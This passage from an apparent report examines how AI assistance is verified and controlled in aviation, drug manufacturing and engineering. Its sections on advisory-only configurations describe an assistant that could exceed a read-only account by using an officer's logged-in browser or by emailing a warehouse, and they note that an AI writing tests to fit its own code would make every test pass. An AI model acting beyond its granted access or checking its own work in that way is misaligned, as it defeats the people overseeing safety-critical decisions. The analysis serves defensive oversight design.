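Reading and approving the assistant's code is only part of this verification. In aviation, the developer also tests the code against its requirements and measures how thoroughly the tests exercise it. Zaeske, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust*, explain the strictest such measure, which DO-178C requires at level A. Under this measure, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

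Suppose an aircraft should brake if its wheels are on the ground and either the pilot presses the pedal or automatic braking is armed. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Wheels on ground | Pedal pressed | Automatic braking armed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Don't brake |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Don't brake |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

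Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the wheels are on the ground, tests 1 and 3 only in the pedal, and tests 3 and 4 only in the automatic braking. If the assistant had written "and" where the requirement says "or", tests 1 and 4 would fail, whether or not the engineer was suspicious of the assistant. The faulty code would pass a weaker pair of tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, and a tired reader might also miss the wrong word.

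Reported test coverage depends on the tool that measures it. Zaeske and colleagues show that decisions in the programming language Rust can be hidden inside a feature called pattern matching, which the wording of DO-178C doesn't cover. A tool that ignored those decisions could report full coverage even if some of them were untested.

Someone also has to derive the expected test results from the requirement, without relying on the assistant's code. If the assistant writes tests to match its own code, they will probably repeat the error of braking only when both the pedal and the automatic system are activated, and every test will pass.

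The requirement itself may be wrong. *AI as Consumer and Participant* (Ji, 2026) examines an example from the specification of SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems. The example requires a vehicle to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road, which would take a deceleration of about 3.9 *g*, more than tyres can achieve on any surface. It doesn't record where the 10 metres came from. When Ji asked a language model about the requirement, the model identified the impossibility from its training, because the design record contained no reasoning to check.

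A more plausible number would be more dangerous. Stopping within 60 metres requires a deceleration of about 0.66 *g*, which good tyres can manage on dry tarmac but not on ice. Unless the record states which road surface the number assumes, a reviewer could confirm that the braking function matches the 60-metre requirement and still approve an unsafe design.

Reviewers also need to know what kinds of mistake the assistant tends to make. An FAA job aid tells the agency's engineers to check that developers have identified known tool problems and to assess whether the developers have ways to mitigate them. For an AI assistant, a developer could collect errors found in past reviews, plant similar ones in new code and measure how many the reviewers catch. This would replace an assumed *d* with a measured one, at least for the kinds of error that someone has already noticed.

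### Standards in preparation

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in preparation, covers AI and functional safety. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, reports that Annex C of the specification's first part addresses the qualification of AI tools. Siddique considers existing tool qualification insufficient for AI that helps with safety analysis, because it covers whether a predictable tool works correctly but not how the tool's output affects the engineer's thinking. Annex C has the same gap, according to Siddique.

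ED-324/ARP6983 sets out a development process for machine-learning components in aircraft systems. It is a joint document from EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies that write many aviation standards. Tan reports that in early October 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December. According to Zietsman, the process traces models to their data instead of tracing code to requirements, and uses statistical limits on performance in place of predictable behaviour. It also calls for a complete description of the conditions in which the component will operate. On that description, the process would suit a neural network that recognises runways, but an assistant that writes ordinary braking code and is not itself installed on the aircraft would still fall under DO-330.

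### Assigning AI to one task at a time

Tan's framework divides a project into small units of work instead of giving a single verdict on whether engineers can trust an AI system. It assigns each unit a form of AI participation, a fallback where needed, and a list of the evidence required for that arrangement. AI may take part in a unit only when all the evidence for that unit is in place.

| Arrangement | How the work gets done | What the framework guarantees |
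|---|---|---|
| Automatic gate | A program checks the AI's output against an approved written rule | Everything admitted satisfies the rule, if the program is sound |
| Statistical gate | A score, calibrated on trusted reference cases, decides which outputs to admit | A limit on the error rate of admitted outputs, for one population and one model version |
| Human acceptance | An authorised person accepts, revises or rejects the AI's draft | An authorised person accepted it |
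| AI advice | An authorised person does the work with AI material to hand | An authorised person did the work |
| Existing tool | A conventional tool with validation evidence does the work | No AI output replaces the tool's result |
| No AI | Usually people do the work | No AI output contributed |

The engineer first asks whether a conventional tool already does the job so well that AI would add nothing. If not, the engineer asks whether AI can usefully contribute and whether its output may become the finished product. If it may, the framework's first choice is an automatic gate, followed by a statistical gate, then human acceptance if neither is available.

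The two arrangements that rely on human judgement guarantee only who made the decision, and Tan says explicitly that AI assistance could make that decision better or worse. Current tool standards give credit for the same kind of review, but the framework describes more honestly what a signature establishes.

For an automatic gate, Tan can calculate whether AI improves on the old process. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the gate admits the AI's work, *h* the share of those cases that the old process would have got wrong, and *s* the share in which the AI's work satisfies the written rule but not the real requirement. If the gate applies its rule perfectly, the overall error rate falls by

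*a* × (*h* − *s*).

As an example with invented rates, suppose the gate admits 80% of designs. Engineers would have got 3% of those wrong, while 1% of them satisfy the rule but miss the real requirement. The overall error rate then falls by 1.6 percentage points. If the gate admits mainly easy designs, of which engineers would have got only 0.5% wrong, the error rate rises by 0.4 points. The calculation also assumes that similar cases recur and that rejected work goes to a fallback as reliable as the old process. Tan offers no such calculation for acceptance by a human reviewer, partly because nothing in the framework limits the reviewer's error rate and partly because seeing the AI's draft may change the reviewer's judgement.

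### The wing-spar case

Tan tried this framework in a case study on the structural analysis of a segment of spar, the main beam inside a wing. The workflow had 17 units: one with an automatic gate, four with human acceptance, six with AI advice and six that kept conventional tools. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the program that generated the spar's geometry, without access to the gate's code or to a reference program that an engineer had approved. The geometry passed all 23 automatic checks. Before the run, Tan had tested the gate on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of the reference program, and it gave the correct result for all of them.

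The difficulty came later, in a part of the workflow that used conventional software. Engineers calculate stress by dividing a structure into a mesh of small elements. If the mesh is fine enough, making the elements smaller should barely change the answer. Tan's rule allowed a change of at most 5%. When the mesh went from about 12,000 elements to 47,000, the highest relevant stress in the spar's flange rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 26%. Even the higher figure was about half of what the metal could bear, so a hurried engineer might have passed it. The software reported that the result had not converged and referred all four stress criteria for engineering judgement. The buckling results had converged and passed.

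The rule excluded the clamped end of the spar, where such calculations often produce misleading peaks, but it should also have excluded the tip, where the model applied the load and a similar peak appeared. According to Tan's records, AI had helped to draft the acceptance criteria, and the author had approved them before seeing any results. It is unclear from the paper whether the AI or the author introduced the omission, but the author missed it when approving the criteria, and it was caught only by the separate convergence requirement. A later check found that the flange stress away from the two ends had changed by only 0.2%, and Tan rightly did not use this to reverse the verdict.

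One successful run is very weak evidence about the AI. With a single trial and no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate is 95%. Tan designed the study, reviewed the work and made the engineering judgements, so the case does not show whether an independent reviewer would have agreed. The study had no manual version for comparison, and Tan does not claim that the AI saved time or that the spar is safe. The case does show that a team can set its criteria in advance and keep to them when the numbers look favourable.

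### Language models in hazard analysis

Engineers have to work out how braking could hurt someone before anyone writes a braking function. If they miss a hazard, it may never become a requirement, and later tests of the requirements won't cover it. Yet IEC 61508 would probably place an AI assistant that drafts hazard analyses in T1, the class that needs the least evidence, because the assistant's output doesn't go into the executable code.

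The newest study, *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, August 2026), describes a system that uses language models to write accident scenarios in the style of confidential reports that pilots, controllers and others have sent to NASA. An output counted as invalid if it broke the required format, left out a field, used a disallowed value or described the wrong outcome. Adding examples to the prompt improved average validity by about 52% relative to a prompt without them, while simple retraining on past reports made it worse. In a second version, a search algorithm chose the contributing factors and the language model wrote only the narrative, which eliminated invalid sets of factors by design.

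A scenario can be valid in this sense and still be physically impossible. The study therefore also measured realism, by comparing each scenario with the most similar real report that the system had not seen. This measure favours scenarios that resemble past incidents, so a correct warning about a danger nobody has reported yet could score badly, although it might be the most useful to an analyst.

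*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) presents a tool for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method in which engineers list everything that controls a system and the commands each controller can give. For each command, they ask four questions: whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. The tool creates an entry for every combination of command and question, and an AI model must either describe the danger or justify leaving the entry empty, so it cannot skip a question. But the model also compiles the list of controllers and commands, so the tool creates no entries for the parking brake if the model leaves it off the list.

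The researchers also had the tool analyse AI-assisted safety tools like itself. Its analysis included all eight of the researchers' principles for governing such a tool, such as keeping a log of every call to the model, when it ran on a pair of strong models, but only three when it ran on a weaker pair. An engineering team that switches to a cheaper model could therefore get a much less complete analysis from the same tool and instructions.

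The measured agreement between several models depends on how their outputs are compared. The first version of the tool's comparison matched items by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when models used different names for the same controllers. Matching words worked better, but still gave agreement 43 to 61 percentage points lower than comparing meanings. Even when the models do agree, the list may be incomplete, because they may all miss the same hazard.

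Siddique collects error rates from earlier studies, mostly of older models. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models on HAZOP, a method for finding how an industrial process could depart from its design, and 19% to 37% of the scenarios the models produced made sense. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 identified in an STPA, another type of hazard analysis. Diemert and Weber judged that 64% of the responses they studied contained useful information. Current models would probably do better, but these results are too poor to justify light review of a model that nobody has tested on the task.

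They also measure only errors in what the models wrote. Suppose a full analysis of a braking system would contain 100 unsafe commands, and an assistant lists 80 of them, 40 with mistakes. An engineer who corrects all 40 has a perfect detection rate, but the analysis is still missing 20 unsafe commands.

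## Advisory-only configurations: how they work and when advice becomes binding in practice

Makers of AI decision-support systems often limit risk with an advisory-only configuration, in which the system cannot act by itself. A pilot, an air traffic controller or a quality officer receives the advice and must decide what to do with it in the middle of the work, whereas an engineer can test AI-written braking code for months before anyone drives the car. Preventing the system from acting by itself does not determine how free the person is to reject its advice.

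### What holds a system to advice

The batch-record assistant needs production data, so the factory has to connect it to the manufacturing system. The strongest option is a one-way hardware link that passes data to the assistant and physically cannot send anything back. A read-only account is weaker, because an administrator can change its permissions. An instruction in the assistant's prompt never to release a batch is not a barrier, because nothing enforces it.

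| Arrangement | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One-way data link | Hardware | Someone adds a second connection |
| Read-only account | Access permissions | An administrator grants wider rights |
| No connection to plant or warehouse controls | The missing connection | The assistant gains access to a program that has one |
| A person must enter the decision in another system | Access permissions, if only people hold the log-in | The assistant works inside a session where the person has already logged in |
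| Hidden (shadow) operation | Access permissions, or only a promise not to look | Staff see the output |
| A person must read the record before signing | Procedure | The person signs without reading |

Advice can become action through ordinary office software. If the assistant can operate the officer's web browser, it may be able to press the release button with the officer's log-in, even though its own account is read-only. If it can email the warehouse that a batch is clear, someone may load the truck. A maker who claims that the assistant cannot reach the controls therefore has to check every account, program and message channel the assistant can use.

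Required human entry combines a technical barrier with a procedure. The barrier can guarantee that a person typed "release" into the warehouse system, but only the procedure requires the person to think first. An officer can satisfy the barrier just by copying the word from one window to another.

Shadow operation removes the software's influence as well as its ability to act. The software processes live data, but the people doing the work do not see its output. SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025), from a European aviation research project, describes a tool that forecasts air traffic complexity and runs in a shadow environment with restricted access. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest proposals, the agency also allows for such trials as a way to gather service experience. Like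 FDA's silent trials, these trials provide no information about the detection rate, *d*. The assistant begins to influence which batches reach patients when the factory switches on the display, even though its code has not changed.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work and authority with their users. Its March 2024 concept paper, which is a non-binding step towards rules, sets out levels 1 to 3. EASA (2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a level 0.

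| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision | No direct user |
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under direction; the user can check every decision and stop every action | Full |
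| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions fairly independently; the user supervises and can intervene | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts; a person can override it when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

A program that predicts where traffic will build up would be level 1A. One that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot accepts or amends, is level 1B. An assistant that sets up the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided to make it is level 2A, because it carries out the actions. EASA's example of level 2B is a virtual co-pilot that shares goals and tasks with the human pilot and discusses them in ordinary language.

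The batch-record assistant would be level 1B if the officer had to enter the decision in a separate system. It would be closer to level 2A if the officer clicked "approve" and the assistant then released the batch in the warehouse system, although the officer's task might feel much the same. EASA tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt and to rate a system by its full capability, not by the mode in use.

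A Level 1 system may still be able to act automatically. In its overview, EASA has the user carry out every action at this level, but a later note in the same paper allows some automatic action, depending on how the operator plans to use the system, without changing the classification. An authority that wants to know whether a system is physically limited to giving advice therefore has to check its connections as well as its level.

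"Full authority" also describes only the user's formal power to decide. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval, so a pilot with three seconds to respond has full authority, as does a controller who sees only the options the software selected. EASA explicitly keeps a system at level 1B if it shows only a subset of the possible alternatives. The user can choose freely among those, but the software has already made part of the decision by leaving out the others.

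The evidence EASA expects depends on both the level and the system's criticality, which the agency rates separately using assurance levels like the software levels A to E described earlier. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only applications whose AI parts do not have to meet level A or B, or the equivalents in air traffic management. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D or its equivalents. A system that only informs the pilot can therefore still be too critical for EASA to accept. But the maker's assumptions about the crew can affect the criticality rating, as the 737 MAX showed.

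### What EASA's proposal asks of assistance systems

On 10 November 2025, EASA published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, to formally consult on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA presents the specifications as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They would apply to EASA's levels 1 and 2, so a system that only gives advice would fall inside the validation boundary. By contrast, FDA's exclusion leaves some clinical decision support outside FDA's boundary.

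120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, summarises the proposal's main articles. An organisation would have to document a risk assessment that classifies each hazard from H1 (deaths) to H5 (no effect) and estimates how likely it is. The result determines an assurance level. A system that advises people would also have to explain its output in a way they can use during operations, and be designed to help them manage errors. The proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in service, and AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check.

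EASA told the trade magazine Halldale that organisations would also have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, any further learning would take place offline, and operators would receive the new model only through a controlled change. These duties would help with a weakness that the UK Civil Aviation Authority found in the SafeTeam traffic forecaster. The tool could not detect a gradual decline in its forecasts and did not seem to show how uncertain they were, so a controller could not have told from the screen whether they had become less reliable.

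The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants firmer limits. It told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that rules should not appear to grant AI even limited operational authority. This objection mainly concerns level 2. The association also considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses, which would rule out many advisory systems too. This second objection is harder to satisfy because a large neural network is difficult to inspect whether or not it can move the controls.

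The requirements still need a link to the rules for aircraft, flight operations and air traffic control. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal would provide this link in 2026. EASA gave the Asia-Pacific authorities a list of its recent work for their September 2026 meeting, which includes the first proposal but not a second. In June, EASA (2026) had instead released a new version of its concept paper that extends the guidance to level 3, with comments invited until 12 August.

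The September paper addresses the gap between formal authority and practice. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. It also calls for evidence that reflects how much people rely on the system. This is a better test than asking whether a person presses the final button, but an authority can apply it only if someone has measured that reliance.

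### What draft Annex 22 would allow in a drug factory

The EU's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing, Annex 22, would allow only static and deterministic models in critical applications, meaning those that affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model's parameters stay fixed during use, and a deterministic model always produces the same output from the same input. Drapeau reports that the draft excludes generative AI and large language models from critical applications. Manufacturers could use them for other work, with qualified staff responsible for confirming that each output is suitable.

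A fixed, repeatable model is easier to test because earlier test results still apply, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. If it overlooks a temperature excursion on page 212 of a record, it will do so every time it processes that record. Drapeau points out that drug makers already validate things that vary, such as biological assays, and argues that variable output is only part of the problem with language models. The other problems include the misplaced confidence and unannounced updates described earlier, and the manufacturer may also be unable to inspect the training data.

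Releasing a batch is clearly critical, so the draft would seem to exclude an assistant that uses a language model to recommend release, even though an officer signs. The manufacturer could argue that the assistant only summarises the record and that the officer makes the critical decision. The summary would then count as non-critical because the officer reviews it, which again assumes that people catch errors. This argument is weak if the officer reads only the summary, because every fact the officer relies on has come through the model.

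Two clauses link the testing of a permitted model to the work of the person using it:

- Clause 3.3 contains the rule, mentioned earlier, that a manufacturer that tests a model less because a person decides should monitor that person's performance like any other manual process. The monitoring also covers training, and the description of the intended use should include the operator's responsibility.
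- Clause 10.5 covers the model in use. Depending on how critical the process is and how thoroughly the manufacturer tested the model, a procedure may require people to review or test every output.

In Drapeau's reading, a manufacturer with less assurance about the model needs more assurance about the people who check it. This improves on giving credit for a signature because the factory has to examine the missing *d*. It also removes much of the saving if the procedure requires the officer to review every record in full.

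Monitoring the operator is harder than monitoring a manual process such as weighing, where a factory can put a known weight on the scale and see what the operator writes down. In routine release work, nobody knows which recommendations were wrong. If *e* is 1%, a second reviewer who rereads 100 records in full will find about one wrong recommendation, which gives almost no information about *d*. The factory would need test records with known errors. Drapeau suggests checking whether a reviewer can detect a fabricated reference, an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation, or an altered fact under realistic time pressure. A pass would apply only to that reviewer, that task, and that version of the system.

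Clause 4.3 would also require the manufacturer to set acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. Drapeau notes, however, that most organisations have never measured the error rate of their human process. A factory that doesn't know how often its officers wrongly release batches cannot show that the assistant is as good.

#### The 2026 workshop and the status of the text

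The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which closed in October 2025, covered the draft together with revised rules on documentation and computerised systems. The replies suggested support for allowing generative AI in some form, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors lead the drafting, began to reconsider the exclusion. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, where experts presented evidence on the first day and the drafting group reviewed it in private on the second.

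Much of the agenda concerned guardrails, meaning controls that prevent, detect or contain a model's errors. EMA asked the experts how reliably guardrails can stop invented data or incorrect recommendations, and what human oversight a factory still needs with guardrails in place. It also asked how to manage high-risk work in which faults are hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. In such work, *d* is low and the consequence is severe, so human review is the weakest justification for lighter testing of the model. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions are too risky for any combination of guardrails and oversight to be enough.

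EMA expects the workshop to produce a report. Drapeau found no final Annex 22 in the EU's manufacturing rules on 11 August 2026, so the July 2025 exclusion was still the published draft position. Under their work plan, the inspectors were to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026.

### Two aviation systems that only advise

Aviation has used advisory systems without machine learning for decades. Two of them show that the word "advisory" is a poor guide to how people use a system or what evidence supports it.

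#### Collision-avoidance advisories

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend. In most airliners it is not connected to the flight controls, so a pilot has to carry out the manoeuvre. Based on its function, it would belong in EASA's level 1B.

Pilots are nevertheless expected to start following the instruction within about five seconds, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do something else, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate their instructions, one to climb and the other to descend, so a crew that disobeys may steer towards the other aircraft. That happened over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002. One crew followed the TCAS instruction to descend, while the other descended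 on a controller's instruction despite a TCAS instruction to climb. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Regulators have told pilots to obey TCAS, so they can't count on a pilot to catch a wrong instruction. A wrong instruction could also cause the collision that the system exists to prevent. Makers normally develop TCAS software to level B, the second-strictest level. The advice is binding, and the evidence for it is close to what a system that flew the manoeuvre itself would need.

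*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a method based on EASA's guidelines to a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks for compression. If such a network had to meet level B, EASA would not accept it at first because of its limit on the criticality of machine-learning systems, even though the network would only give advice.

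#### Take-off performance applications

Before each flight, pilots work out the engine thrust and speeds they need for take-off. Many do this by entering the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather into an application on a tablet or laptop. The application is usually not covered by the aircraft's certification, and the airline gets it approved as part of its operating procedures, which require the crew to cross-check the numbers. Regulators assume that a malfunction would have at most a minor effect.

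On 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 prepared to leave Melbourne for Dubai. The first officer entered a take-off weight of 262.9 tonnes into the laptop instead of 362.9 tonnes. The application correctly calculated the thrust and speeds for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter, and the crew's checks did not catch the mistake. During take-off, the tail struck the runway. The captain applied full thrust, but the aircraft ran past the end of the runway before it lifted off. The crew returned to Melbourne and landed with all 275 people on board unhurt.

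The crew missed the one wrong digit partly because they had little sense of what the correct take-off figures should be. Australia's accident investigators noted that the pilots flew several types of aircraft at very different weights, so they regularly saw a wide range of take-off speeds. Five years earlier, a Boeing 747 freighter had crashed on take-off from Halifax, Canada, killing all seven people on board. Investigators there concluded that the crew had probably calculated their take-off figures using the weight from the previous flight.

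Validation for the intended use could have exposed the danger in both accidents, because that use includes tired people typing numbers before departure. More thorough verification of the calculator's arithmetic would not have prevented them, because neither accident required a software fault. An automatic comparison with the weight on the aircraft's loading document would have caught the Melbourne error without relying on anyone to notice that a speed looked wrong.

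Crews are free to reject the application's answer, but they have no other convenient way to get one. They can rely on it almost as heavily as on TCAS, even though there is much less evidence that the application works.

### What makes advice binding

Advice is binding in practice when the person would follow it even if it were wrong. This is more likely when the person has too little time to check the advice, the default favours acceptance, there is a penalty for refusing, or there is no other source to consult.

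These pressures are weak for another SafeTeam prototype, which warns pilots that their approach to the runway is likely to become unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast. Pilots in focus groups said that they usually recognise an unstable approach and know what to do, and the UK authority's review concluded that the warning would be nice to have but would not contribute to their initial decisions. Pilots have their instruments and training, so they can ignore a wrong warning, but a correct one may add little.

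| System | Time to decide | Cost of refusing | Other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advisory | Seconds | Breach of procedure, possible collision | Very little, especially in cloud |
| Take-off application | Minutes | Recalculation and delay | A second calculation, if its inputs are independent |
| Unstable-approach warning | Short | Little, if the pilot judges the approach correctly | Instruments and experience |
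| Batch-record assistant | Hours in principle | Depends on the factory | The full record |

Advice can become binding without any change that would prompt a regulator to reassess the tool. In its review of the traffic forecaster, the UK authority noted that national authorities have no dedicated certification route for advisory-only forecasting tools like this one. One reason is that operations manuals already name the person responsible for the decision. Certification becomes a higher priority once a tool goes beyond advice and becomes primary in safety-critical work. But the authority also warned that repeated use under a heavy workload may lead to automation bias. The controllers could come to depend on the forecasts gradually over several busy summers, with no clear date when the tool stopped being advisory.

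#### The quality officer's freedom to refuse

The officer who releases batches has far more time than a pilot with a TCAS warning, because a batch can wait in the warehouse overnight. But suppose, for illustration, that a full review takes three hours and following the assistant's links takes ten minutes. An officer with five batches a day would need 15 hours to read everything and 50 minutes to follow the links. If the factory planned its staffing around the shorter time, the officer would be under time pressure even though the medicine could wait. FDA's criterion 4 for clinical software considers how urgent the decision is, and a test of that kind could miss pressure caused by staffing.

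Defaults can also make advice binding in practice. The signature screen might open with "release" already selected, or the logistics department might book a truck as soon as the assistant recommends release. The officer can still refuse, but that takes more work than the single click needed to accept, and may mean cancelling the truck.

The factory's override rules may also penalize disagreement. If officers must explain why they disagree with the assistant but not why they agree, refusing takes more work. An officer who wrongly refuses is also solely responsible for the delay, while one who wrongly accepts can point to the system. It makes sense to ask for explanations of disagreement, since they could reveal a fault in the model, but asking for a short reason in both cases would at least make the work more equal.

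The officer can also check the full record, which US rules require the quality unit to review. How useful this is depends on how much time the officer has and how practiced they are at reading records. A new officer who has only seen records through the assistant may be in the same position as the Melbourne crew, with no feeling for what a normal record looks like.

The override log cannot show how free the officers are to reject the assistant's advice. If they never replace a correct recommendation, the share they override is *e* × *d*, where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors the officers catch. Suppose they override 10 out of 2,000 recommendations, or 0.5%. The log would look the same whether the assistant was wrong 10 times and the officers caught every error, or it was wrong 40 times and they caught a quarter of the errors, wrongly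 releasing or rejecting 30 batches. A high acceptance rate can therefore occur when the advice is excellent and the officers are careful, or when the advice is mediocre and nobody feels able to refuse it.

### Deciding whether advice is admissible

If operators might follow any advice that appears on the screen, one response is to check the advice before they see it. *ADMITBench*, a white paper published in August 2026 by Misra, Vyas and colleagues at the company Refiant and Imperial College London, proposes a framework for judging advice from language models in industrial plants. The framework evaluates recorded advice offline and does not block anything in a running plant, but the same kind of check could be used to decide which advice operators see.

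The framework evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. A model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor, then recommend a step that breaks the plant's procedure or relies on a faulty flow meter. It would still pass a test of diagnostic skill. A model that can't identify the fault but tells the operator to hold and call a supervisor may have given the right advice. The framework therefore treats "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority.

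The model has to put its advice into a structured record with the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks performed and a way to recover if the action goes wrong. The record then faces five gates:

| Gate | What it tests |
|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and refers to things that exist in the plant |
| T1 | The evidence is available, current and consistent with the state of the plant |
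| T2 | The advice addresses the relevant hazard, or hands the decision upward |
| T3 | The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure |
| T4 | A simulation or set of rules predicts no unacceptable physical result within a set time |

Advice that fails any gate is ineligible and gets no overall score. Advice that passes them all gets a weighted score, with T1 and T2 counting for 15% each, T3 for 20%, T4 for 30% and the usefulness of the action for 20%. Without the gates, advice that completely exceeded the model's authority but was otherwise perfect would score 80% and might score higher than a more modest, permissible suggestion.

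The model can have one of three grades of authority. At A0, it may explain, set priorities and recommend checks or escalation, but may not directly instruct anyone to change the plant, so even a technically excellent valve setting fails. This makes A0 stricter than EASA's level 1B, which covers any support for choosing an action as long as the person decides. At A1, the model may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. At A2, it may propose actions within a fixed set and operating range. The plant can narrow this authority during an incident, but the model cannot widen it by claiming that the situation requires it.

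For the batch-record assistant, an A0 limit might allow "check the temperature excursion on page 212" but not "release". The officer would then have to reach the release decision without an answer to accept, which would weaken the default. The limit would also make the assistant less useful to a factory that bought it for quick decisions. It would not prevent omissions, because an assistant that overlooked page 212 would display no warning. A gate could catch that only if the factory's rules required every record of advice to account for every excursion.

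Misra and colleagues have so far built profiles (files of plant-specific rules) for a cooled chemical reactor and a distillation column. One of the column cases tests whether a model that lacks authority escalates instead of acting. The white paper gives no results for any language model, so nobody yet knows how often current models would fail the gates. Nobody knows how well the framework would transfer to an unfamiliar plant either, because the same project wrote both profiles. The verdicts also depend on the engineers who write the rules. If a profile contains a wrong pressure limit, the evaluator will apply it consistently and could approve dangerous advice.

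The framework also does not measure what operators do with advice that passes. The white paper leaves automation bias and alarm fatigue to separate studies. An operator who knows that everything on the screen has passed five checks has good reason to trust it, and so may look less carefully for errors the checks cannot detect. A plant that filtered its advice this way would have to measure *d* again after installing the filter.

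## Named human signers: what a signature certifies and what it cannot

An advisory-only system leaves the final decision to a person, and in regulated work that person usually has to sign for it. The signature is a common reason for validating the software less. But the laws that create signing roles mostly cover who may sign and what they vouch for, with much less on how the signer must reach the conclusion.

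### Who may sign, and for what

The table covers four lines of work. Drug manufacturing appears twice because American and European law differ.

| Signer | Qualifications | Power | What the signature asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality unit, US drug factories | Enough education, training or experience for the task | Approve or reject materials, procedures and finished drugs | The unit reviewed the batch's records, and the factory investigated any errors |
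| Qualified Person, EU drug factories | Normally a degree of at least four years in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or a related science, and two years' experience of testing medicines | Certify a batch, which cannot go on sale otherwise | The factory made and checked the batch as the law and the product's marketing authorisation require |
| Certifying staff, EU aircraft maintenance | A licence, and authorisation from the maintenance organisation for the type of aircraft | Release the aircraft to service | The organisation did the work properly, and no known fault endangers the flight |
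| Licensed engineer in responsible charge, US states | Normally an accredited degree, four years' experience and two examinations | Seal drawings that authorities will not accept without a seal | The engineer had direct control of the work and personally supervised it |
| Clinical safety officer, English health IT | Registration as a clinician, and knowledge of risk management | Approve the safety case | The organisation followed the required process for managing clinical risk |

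US drug rules give the power to approve or reject a batch to a quality control unit, which can be a department or one person. In Europe, Directive 2001/83/EC makes one individual, the Qualified Person, responsible for certifying each batch, and national authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects this duty. Nobody could personally check everything that goes into a batch, so Annex 16 of the EU's manufacturing rules lets the Qualified Person delegate many of the checks to trained staff or outside firms. The Qualified Person must have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified.

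An AI assistant that summarises batch records does some of this delegated work. By the logic of Annex 16, a Qualified Person who relies on the summaries needs evidence that they are reliable, so the factory can't cite the signature as a reason not to collect that evidence.

Under US aviation rules, a signature approves an aircraft's return to service only for the work performed, so a mechanic who signs for a new tyre doesn't vouch for the engine. In Europe, certifying staff must have had six months of relevant experience in the previous two years, but their signature alone is not enough after a critical task. The organisation must also use a method of catching errors, usually an inspection by a second qualified person who did not do the work.

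In 1990, a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet in flight and the captain was pulled halfway through the opening, though he survived. The maintenance manager who had signed for the windscreen had also fitted it, and 84 of the 90 bolts were slightly too thin. He had chosen them by comparing them with an old bolt, although a parts catalogue was available. The procedures did not require a second inspection of that job.

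The engineer's seal comes closest to certifying how the signer worked, because an engineer who applies it asserts that they personally supervised the work. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had replaced long hanger rods with pairs of shorter ones, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm put its review stamp on the fabricator's drawings, but nobody there had calculated whether the connections would hold. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible.

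Florida's engineering rules include a test of responsible charge. The engineer who seals a design must be able to answer questions about the decisions in it, such as the choice of materials and methods of analysis, in enough detail to show real involvement. An inspector could ask an engineer similar questions about a sealed design drafted by an AI system. However, many states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers from licensing, so the test would not cover much of the engineering in factories.

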